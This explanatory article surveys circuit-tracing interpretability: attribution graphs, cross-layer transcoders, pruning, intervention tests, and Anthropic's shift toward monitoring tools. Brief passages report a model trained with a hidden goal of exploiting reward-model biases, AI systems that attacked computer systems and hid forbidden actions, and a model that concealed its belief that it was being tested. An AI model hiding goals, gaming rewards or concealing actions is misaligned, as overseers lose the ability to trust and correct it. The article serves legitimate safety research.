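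The graph's nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the errors and the possible outputs. *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025), the open-source version of the method, includes as outputs the ten most likely next tokens, or fewer if fewer cover 95% of the probability. An error node represents the part of one MLP output that the features fail to reconstruct. It has outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so a trace stops when it reaches one.

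The sum is exact only for the recorded prompt. Changing a word changes the attention weights, and the new prompt needs a new graph.

### Indirect influence and pruning

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. To decide which nodes matter, Ameisen and colleagues measure each node's influence on the output over all paths, including those that run through other features. They take the absolute value of every edge's weight and rescale each node's incoming weights so that they add up to 1.

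For example, in a small invented graph, the output gets 0.7 of its input from one feature and 0.3 from an error node. The feature gets 0.5 of its input from a token and 0.5 from another error node. The token's influence on the output is the product of the shares along the path, 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35. The error nodes account for the remaining 0.65, of which 0.3 is direct and 0.35 comes through the feature.

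In a real graph, many paths of different lengths connect the same two nodes. If the matrix $A$ now holds the rescaled edges, then $A^2$ holds the strengths of all two-step paths, $A^3$ those of three-step paths, and so on. The total is

$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I-A)^{-1} - I.$$

Pruning ranks the nodes by their influence on the output and keeps the top-ranked ones that together account for 80% of the total influence. It then keeps the edges that carry 98% of the remaining influence. This typically leaves about a tenth of the nodes and one in 500 edges.

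The cost shows up in the completeness score, which measures how much of each node's input comes from features and tokens rather than errors, giving more weight to influential nodes. Nodes that pruning removes count as errors. Ameisen and colleagues give these figures for another acronym prompt, about an "International Advanced Security Group":

| Share of node influence kept | Nodes left | Completeness |
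|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

### Grouping features by hand

The remaining features often overlap in meaning. For example, three features active on "Digital" each respond to the word in different cases and contexts. The acronym depends only on the word starting with D, and all three features have positive edges to the same later nodes. The researchers merge such features into a supernode, a group of features that play the same role on the prompt.

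The simplified "DAG" graph has three main paths, which start from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". The features for each word promote features for saying its initial in the right place, such as "say D_" and "say _A". These lead to a "say DAG" feature and to the output. Features that indicate an acronym also support the output directly. "National" has almost no influence in the graph. The researchers suspect that it matters mainly by changing where the model attends, an effect the graph doesn't show because the attention patterns are frozen.

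Supernodes are necessary partly because dictionaries divide concepts too finely. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Larger dictionaries had narrower features. Grouping features by hand is slow and probably loses information, but the automatic clustering they tried could not produce all the groupings they needed. *ADAG* (2026) automates part of this work for graphs made of neurons. It uses a language model to describe each supernode from the inputs that activate it and the outputs it promotes.

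### How much of the graph do features explain?

The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that traces back to the prompt's tokens rather than to errors. In the tiny graph, the output gets 0.7 of its input from a feature, and the feature gets 0.5 of its input from a token, so the replacement score is 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35. The completeness score is higher because it gives partial credit, and here it lies between 0.5 and 0.7.

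On the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", where the next word is "telephone", the CLT graph had a replacement score of 0.61, compared with 0.37 for the per-layer transcoder graph. Completeness was almost the same, at 0.80 and 0.78, so the graphs differ mainly in how errors accumulate along a path. If features supply 80% of the input at every step, a two-step path keeps 64% of the influence and a four-step path keeps 41%.

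Paths are shorter with a CLT than with per-layer transcoders. On the analogy "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", they averaged 2.3 steps from token to output, compared with 3.7. The per-layer graph contained a path of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next, and the CLT reduced this path to features in the first layer. Such chains may arise because the residual stream grows as it passes through the model, so later layers have to amplify older information to keep it readable. But the per-layer graph also showed Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other in turn, and the CLT graph did not. If the original model does this too, the CLT graph is less accurate, though easier to read.

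These are single prompts, but CLTs also had the advantage on average across Ameisen and colleagues' test prompts. Researchers from five organisations, including Google DeepMind and EleutherAI, repeated the comparison on GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B and again found an advantage for CLTs. *The Circuits Research Landscape* (Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) reports that CLTs generally scored higher even with about the same number of parameters, though per-layer transcoders were not dramatically worse. McDougall and colleagues found that a CLT graph needed fewer nodes to account for the same influence on one acronym prompt given to Gemma 3 1B.

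Neurons can also serve as nodes. They did much worse than both kinds of transcoder in the original comparison. Shabalin and Piotrowski later found that, at 10 to 100 active units per token, neurons matched or beat some transcoders, but not those of Gemma Scope.

The replacement score uses absolute values, so inputs of +10 and −9 count as nearly equal influences even though their net effect is 1. The score measures how strongly nodes connect to the output, which can differ from how much of the output they explain. It can also fall even when predictions become more accurate. In *The Circuits Research Landscape*, further training on GPT-2's predictions reduced the difference between the transcoders' predictions and the model's from 0.33 to 0.20 on a standard measure, but the replacement score fell from 0.723 to 0.705.

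For some prompts, the features explain too little of the computation to trace it. When Ameisen and colleagues used words with scrambled letters to ask Claude 3.5 Haiku for password-stealing software, it refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so they could not trace what had triggered the refusal. The graphs also leave out inactive features by default, so they don't show causes that work by keeping a feature switched off.

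### Connections that exist only on paper

An attribution graph describes one prompt. For a general account of how features interact, researchers can look at virtual weights, which do not depend on the input. In a CLT, the virtual weight from $s$ to $t$ is the dot product of $t$'s encoder vector with the sum of $s$'s decoder vectors for the layers in between:

$$V_{st} = \Big(\sum_{\ell_s\le\ell<\ell_t} W_{dec,s}^{\ell_s\to\ell}\Big)\cdot W_{enc,t}.$$

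Because feature vectors overlap, two features can have a large virtual weight between them but never be active on the same text. Such a connection has no effect in practice and is called interference between weights. For a feature that promotes the names of games, many of the largest virtual weights led to unrelated concepts. Ameisen and colleagues checked the weights of 1,000 features against about 150 million tokens. Even above the 99.9999th percentile, a significant proportion of positive weights joined features that were never active together in this sample, though some of these pairs may be active together in other text.

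One remedy is to weight each connection by how often and how strongly the two features are active together. The researchers call this target-weighted expected residual attribution (TWERA):

$$V_{st}^{\mathrm{TWERA}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_t a_s]}{\mathbb{E}[a_t]}\,V_{st}.$$

The fraction is the source's average activation, weighted toward the tokens on which the target is most active. Suppose one source has a virtual weight of 5 but is never active when the target is, while another has a weight of 1 and an activation of 2 whenever the target is active. Their TWERA values are 0 and 2, so the source that is active with the target now ranks first. For the games feature, the new ranking removed many unrelated concepts and kept sensible ones, such as a feature for ultimate frisbee.

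If a third source has a virtual weight of −5 and always prevents the target from activating, the two never occur together, so its value is also 0 despite its strong effect. TWERA also ranks some connections with tiny virtual weights near the top just because the two features often occur together. Another remedy is to look only at features active in a narrow domain. On two-digit addition, most of the remaining connections made sense without any reweighting. Neither approach covers connections that run through attention.

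### What frozen attention hides

The same gap affects graphs of single prompts. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The attribution graph has edges from the earlier "Sally" to the output, which show only that the model copied the name, not why it attended to that word. Ameisen and colleagues call their graphs "essentially useless" for prompts like this.

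Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, addressed this gap in July 2025. An attention head computes a score for each pair of positions from the residual stream at the position that receives information (the query, $x_q$) and at the position that supplies it (the key, $x_k$). If each vector is a sum of feature vectors, the score splits into one term for every pair of features:

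$$x_q^\top W_{QK}\,x_k = \sum_{i,j} a_i\,a_j\,\big(v_i^\top W_{QK}\,v_j\big) + \text{bias and error terms}.$$

Here feature $i$ is active at the query and feature $j$ at the key. Their vectors are $v_i$ and $v_j$, and $W_{QK}$ is the head's fixed matrix. The largest terms show which pairs of features made the head attend to a word.

The researchers also have to know which heads carried each edge. In a CLT graph, one edge can cross many layers, and at each layer the information can pass through any head or stay in the residual stream. With ten heads per layer, five layers allow 11⁵, or about 161,000, combinations. Kamath and colleagues avoid this by training SAEs on the residual stream at every layer and drawing edges only between neighbouring layers, so that no edge passes through more than one head in sequence. However, this makes edges through MLP layers nonlinear, which brings back the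 problem that transcoders solved. They also tried dictionaries that keep the transcoders, but errors built up across layers until error nodes dominated.

For "Aunt Sally", the method found two stages. At the first mention, heads connected a feature for first names on "Sally" with a feature for titles on "Aunt", which marked "Sally" as an aunt's name. At the second "Aunt", other heads attended to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. To test this, the researchers reduced the aunt-or-uncle feature on "Sally", but only where it affected the scores of the important heads, about 3–10% of all heads. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common aunt names instead.

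To the researchers' surprise, the method also showed that when the model was asked whether a banana is yellow, some heads attended to "banana" if the colour fitted and others if it did not. The model did not seem to work out the banana's colour first and then compare it with "yellow". Replacing the "yellow" feature with a "red" one in the heads' inputs changed the answer from yes to no. The same heads appeared to check whether "18+5=23" was correct.

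These terms explain a head's scores but not its final attention pattern, which depends on how the scores compare across positions. A word can receive the most attention because the other words scored low, and finding out why they scored low still takes manual inspection. The analysis of "Aunt Sally" also left out word order, which would matter if the text mentioned two aunts.

### Open tools and what they cost

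Anyone can now trace circuits in small open models. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced the release of circuit-tracer in May of that year. The library builds and prunes graphs and lets users change features to test them. Hanna and colleagues tested it on models with up to 14 billion parameters. The website Neuronpedia offers the same functions for Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3-4B without any programming. A user still needs a trained dictionary, and the main published sets cover these models:

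| Model family | Per-layer transcoders | Cross-layer transcoders |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 2B | 2B |
| Llama 3.2 | 1B | 1B |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 8B (base model) |
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 270M and 1B |

CLTs are available for fewer and smaller models because each feature needs a decoder for every later layer, so the number of parameters grows with the square of the number of layers. Ameisen and colleagues estimated that a CLT with 2 million features for Gemma 2 2B would take about 210 hours to train on one Nvidia H100 GPU, and one with 5 million features for the 9-billion-parameter version would take about 3,844 hours. They found that CLTs were still at least as good as per-layer transcoders for the same amount of compute, because they need fewer features.

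Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) released *CLT-Forge*, a library that also covers training. They used it to train a CLT with about a million features for Llama 3.2 1B in 17 hours on eight H100s. Compression reduced the storage for the model's recorded activations from about 20 terabytes to 4. The resulting graphs had replacement scores of about 0.8, but the library still holds attention fixed and doesn't explain how it is computed.

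*Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, November 2026) presents ByteDance's CLT for Qwen3-8B. For each token, it keeps the 360 strongest features across all 36 layers combined. Earlier methods either fix the number of active features in each layer or control it indirectly through a penalty. The new CLT left 27.1% of the variation in the MLP outputs unexplained, compared with 32.2% for a JumpReLU version that used 452 features. Fixing the total also made each training step 2.9 times as fast.

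Using a shared total instead of a fixed number per layer reduced the unexplained share only slightly, from 27.6% to 27.1%. The middle of the model remained a weak spot. In layers 15 to 19, the fixed number left more than 40% unexplained, and the shared total reduced this by only 1.3 to 1.6 percentage points.

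## What has circuit tracing found, and do its circuits match the model's own?

The best-known results of circuit tracing come from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), which used the CLT of 30 million features to draw attribution graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku. A graph describes the replacement model and is only a hypothesis about Claude, so the researchers changed the features in Claude itself and checked whether its answers changed as the graph predicted.

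### Four circuits and their tests

Claude completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The graph contained two routes to this answer. One was a memorised link between the two cities. The other took two steps, in which Dallas features activated Texas features, which then combined with features for saying a capital to promote "Austin".

To test the Texas step, the researchers traced the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas to find the features that stood for California. Then, in the Dallas prompt, they suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, and Claude answered "Sacramento". Some swaps involving places that are not US states also changed the answer but needed a stronger intervention. Suppressing the Dallas features led Claude to name other state capitals, while suppressing the features for saying a capital led it to give words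 that are not capitals.

The second case is a rhyming couplet. After a first line ending in "grab it", Claude wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, although the researchers had expected Claude to find the rhyme only at the end of the second line. The graph for the word "like" led back to the same "rabbit" features, so the planned ending also influenced the words before it. Suppressing the "rabbit" features made Claude write a transition that suited "habit" instead.

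The researchers then injected features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in 25 randomly chosen poems, and Claude ended the line with the injected word in 70% of cases. In the couplet, this kind of intervention had an effect only at the line break. The researchers found planned-word features in only about half of the poems they examined. Claude may not plan in the others, or it may plan words for which the CLT lacks features.

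When Claude adds 36 and 59, one path estimates that the sum is near 92, another computes the last digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9, and the two combine to give 95. When asked how it got the answer, Claude described the school method of adding the ones and carrying the 1. Lindsey and colleagues point out that a model learns to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, which is a different process from learning to do them.

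The feature for adding a 6 and a 9 is also active in text without any explicit sum. In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, it helps Claude predict the year, because the volume number plus 1959 gives 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for adding two 9s, the prediction changed to 1998.

The last case concerns a separate model whose hidden goal was to exploit supposed biases in reward models, the networks often used in training to score a language model's responses. One supposed bias was a preference for recipes with chocolate. The graphs linked features for these biases to the model's odd behaviour, and inhibiting those features cut the rate of one trained-in quirk from about 48% to 12%. The researchers knew about the goal in advance, so the test does not show that they would have found an unknown one.

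Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose the published cases from these successes and describe them as existence proofs. Even in these cases, the graphs capture only a small fraction of what the model does. We can conclude that Claude sometimes plans a rhyme or reasons in two steps, but we can't tell how often.

### What an intervention can test

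To inhibit a feature, the researchers set its activation to a negative multiple of its recorded value and add the resulting change to Claude's MLP outputs. A CLT feature writes to many layers, so they must also choose an intervention layer, which is the last layer where they apply the change. Up to and including that layer, they hold the MLP outputs at their recorded values plus the change. This method, called constrained patching, prevents the MLPs in those layers from reacting to the change.

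The procedure also guarantees part of the result. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a Dallas feature at layer 3 has an activation of 4 and a virtual weight of 0.5 to a Texas feature at layer 6 on the same token. The edge between them is therefore 2. The researchers set the Dallas feature to −4 and choose layer 10 as the intervention layer. The activation falls by 8, so the input to the Texas feature falls by 8 × 0.5 = 4. Because the procedure holds Claude's own layers fixed, this would happen even if those layers would have cancelled the change. A weaker Texas feature in this experiment is therefore not evidence for the edge.

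After layer 10, Claude's layers run freely, so their results can differ from the graph's predictions. A mechanism missing from the graph may outweigh the predicted effect. The graph may also show a path through several features that does not exist in Claude. This would be a failure of mechanistic faithfulness, the degree to which a replacement model reaches its results by the same steps as the original. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to changes in Claude's output. In the Dallas case, Claude's output of "Sacramento" is better evidence than any drop in the Texas features.

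They also labelled and grouped the features before measuring the effects, so they could not adjust the groups to fit the results. But they ran these tests only on cases they had picked out as interesting.

Causal tests can still mislead. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that interpretability methods, including causal ones, can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. The title refers to a 2009 study in which a standard analysis of a dead salmon's brain scan found regions that seemed to respond to human emotions. They propose testing each explanation against explicit alternatives. For the Dallas prompt, one alternative is that strongly activated California features would produce "Sacramento" whether or not Claude normally goes through Texas. The swap alone cannot rule this out. The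 suppression experiments help, because Claude still named a state capital when Dallas was suppressed, but for a different state.

### Tests across many features

Ameisen and colleagues compared graphs with interventions more systematically. They switched off features in the original model and compared the size of each effect with the feature's influence in the graph. The rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 would mean that the two rankings matched exactly. The graph is therefore a good guide to which features matter, but it ranks some of them incorrectly.

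They also made the same change in the original and replacement models and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, and the errors compounded over later layers. Predictions about a feature's immediate effect are therefore more reliable than predictions about long chains, which researchers often most want to explain.

A test from September 2026 also supports the use of influence scores. In *Circuit-Diff*, Friedman and Song (2026) edited single facts in the weights of Gemma 2 2B, for example to make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. They used the same CLT to draw graphs before and after each edit, and ranked the features that appeared or disappeared by how much their influence had changed. They then inserted the top 5% into the unedited model as a group, using constrained patching, and measured the change in the new or old answer's logit,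 the score that the model converts into a probability. For comparison, they patched the same number of features chosen by their influence in an ordinary graph.

| Features chosen by | Rise in the new answer's logit | Fall in the old answer's logit |
|---|---|---|
| Change after the edit | 9.98 | 42.4 |
| Influence in one graph | 5.90 | 41.3 |

These results cover 24 edits. When Friedman and Song kept only features that had changed more than they did on unrelated facts, the influence ranking lowered the old answer more, by 35.3 against 24.8. Their own selection also had much larger effects than random features or the most active ones. An ordinary graph therefore finds the features that support the model's current answer about as well as a method that compares the model before and after the edit, but it is worse at finding the features that would produce a different answer.

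Editing the fact also lowered the CLT's replacement score by a median of about 0.3 on prompts about that fact, but barely changed the score on neighbouring facts. The CLT missed much of the relevant computation after only one fact changed, so a CLT trained on one version of a model may describe a later version poorly.

### Do CLTs skip steps?

CLTs may also be biased towards circuits with too few steps. Training does not reward a CLT for computing the MLP outputs in the same order as the model, so an early feature can directly produce a result in a later layer that the model computes in several steps.

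In 2026, researchers demonstrated this in a two-layer model that they had built by hand, so that they knew its true circuit. The model computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where each input is +1 or −1 and XOR is true when its two inputs differ. The first layer has four neurons:

$$e=\mathrm{ReLU}(a-b-1),\quad f=\mathrm{ReLU}(b-a-1),$$
$$g=\mathrm{ReLU}(c-d-1),\quad h=\mathrm{ReLU}(d-c-1).$$

The second layer has one neuron, which combines them:

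$$i=\mathrm{ReLU}(e+f+g+h-1).$$

If a and c are 1 and b and d are −1, then e and g are 1, f and h are 0, and i is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. If c and d are equal instead, both g and h are 0, and i is 1 − 1 = 0.

A CLT trained on all 16 possible inputs reproduced the outputs of both layers perfectly, but with enough pressure towards sparsity it used no second-layer features. Instead, eight first-layer features formed a lookup table. Four each activated on one of the four inputs that make the whole expression true, and wrote the results for both layers directly. The other four activated when one XOR was false.

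Suppose we erase e on the first input above, before the second layer reads it. In the real model, i falls from 1 to 0. In the CLT, i stays at 1, because a first-layer feature writes it without using e. Per-layer transcoders cannot skip e in this way, and the one for the second layer learned to read the four intermediate values.

The usual sparsity penalty favours the shortcut because it uses the combined length of a feature's decoder vectors. If two features, one per layer, each have an activation of 1 and a decoder vector of length 1, their penalties add up to 2 before the tanh is applied. A single feature with the same activation and both vectors has a combined length of √2, so its penalty is about 1.41. The tanh increases this advantage when activations are high, because each strongly active feature then incurs a penalty of about 1, however many layers it writes to. The two features then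 incur a total penalty of about 2, compared with about 1 for the single feature.

A CLT can easily store a separate answer for each input when a model has only 16 possible inputs. Language has far too many combinations for this, so a CLT trained on a language model should have to keep many intermediate steps. The same researchers looked for signs of the bias in real models. In GPT2-small, their CLT often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, while per-layer transcoders trained together under matched conditions had similar numbers in all layers. In Gemma 2 2B, nearly all the contribution to the top output in CLT graphs came from the first two layers, whereas in graphs made with per-layer transcoders it built up steadily across the model.

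Both patterns are consistent with the theory but don't prove it. If the model carries a feature unchanged from an early layer to a late one, a CLT should represent it once, in the early layer, and this would look the same as a shortcut. Separate teams also trained the two Gemma dictionaries, which may explain part of the difference.

The most specific evidence comes from the text of the MIT software licence, where Gemma 2 2B predicts "sell" after a list of verbs. The per-layer graph contained late features for lists of present-tense verbs and features for words about selling, which suggested that the model uses general grammar and adds a memorised correction. The CLT graph had nothing equivalent to the verb-list features and ran almost directly from the first two layers to the output, which suggested pure memorisation.

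The verb-list features also respond to text other than the licence. They were active at the expected place in 11 of 20 new texts with such lists and in none of 20 control texts. Steering against them changed "sell" to "selling", with a similar effect on an invented licence that the model could not have memorised. This is good evidence that the features can influence the model's choice of verb form, but weaker evidence about the licence itself. There, the model might still rely mostly on memory, and the per-layer transcoders might make grammar look more important than it is.

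The two kinds of graph also differed in Anthropic's Copenhagen and Denmark example, but both showed the model finding the country in broadly the same way. The difference in the licence example is more serious because the choice of dictionary changes the conclusion.

One possible remedy is to penalise the decoder vector for each layer separately, so that the penalty grows when a feature writes to more layers. One person who tried a version of this on Qwen3 models saw little change in how active features were distributed across layers, perhaps because the tanh still levels off. Another possible remedy is to let each feature write only to the next few layers. A CLT could then still skip steps, but only over short distances, and it would take less compute to train.

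CLTs produce shorter paths, a practical advantage that may outweigh some of this bias. A per-layer graph needs a feature for every step, so one missing feature can break a long path, and the reader has to interpret every step that remains. A CLT can skip the missing step and connect the features on either side of it directly. The shorter path may be enough to show which words in a prompt led to an answer, but it is a poor guide to whether the model reasoned or memorised.

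If CLTs tend to remove intermediate steps, that bias is unlikely to have produced the Texas features in the Dallas graph, and the swap to California is independent evidence for them. The direct route from Dallas to Austin is more doubtful, because a CLT could create such a route by merging steps.

### Results in other models

Work on open models suggests that the method is not limited to Claude. *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a digest of research papers, reported in July 2025 that attribution graphs had replicated across several models but explained only a minority of prompts, consistent with Anthropic's own estimate of about a quarter.

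Yang, Xiong and colleagues extended the method to images in *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models* (2026). They trained per-layer transcoders on the version of Gemma 3 4B that accepts both images and text. They then traced circuits for arithmetic shown in an image, a mistake about a hand with six fingers, and an association between Mars and the space shuttle. Features that combined visual and verbal concepts appeared only in the higher layers.

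They changed features and moved parts of one circuit into another, and concluded that the circuits are causal. However, they ran every intervention on a version of Gemma with transcoders in place of its MLP layers, and judged the effects by inspection. The interventions show that the circuits control this replacement model. To show that Gemma itself works the same way, they would have to repeat the interventions in the original model, as Lindsey and colleagues did with Claude.

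### Anthropic's change of priorities

The team that developed circuit tracing no longer focuses mainly on explaining models' mechanisms in full. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (3 December 2026) wrote that the team had long aimed to understand models completely by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. It now favours work likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, along with research that describes models at other levels of detail.

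One reason is that newer models solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so anyone reading only their text may miss signs of bad behaviour. Another is that AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to know what led to this. A complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult to produce, while tools that translate its internal activity into text have improved faster. Anthropic already uses such tools in monitoring, though the team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence. A year earlier, Google DeepMind's interpretability team had announced a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

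*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents one of these translation tools, developed at Anthropic. The method trains two copies of the model under study, one to describe an activation vector in words and the other to rebuild the vector from the description. During a pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but did not say so.

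An auditor can use a description of this kind to learn what information is present at one point in the model. Unlike an attribution graph, it does not show which earlier features produced that information. The description may also be unfaithful, because training rewards any description that lets the second copy rebuild the vector, whether or not it is true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their audit findings with independent methods, including other interpretability techniques and changes to the prompt.
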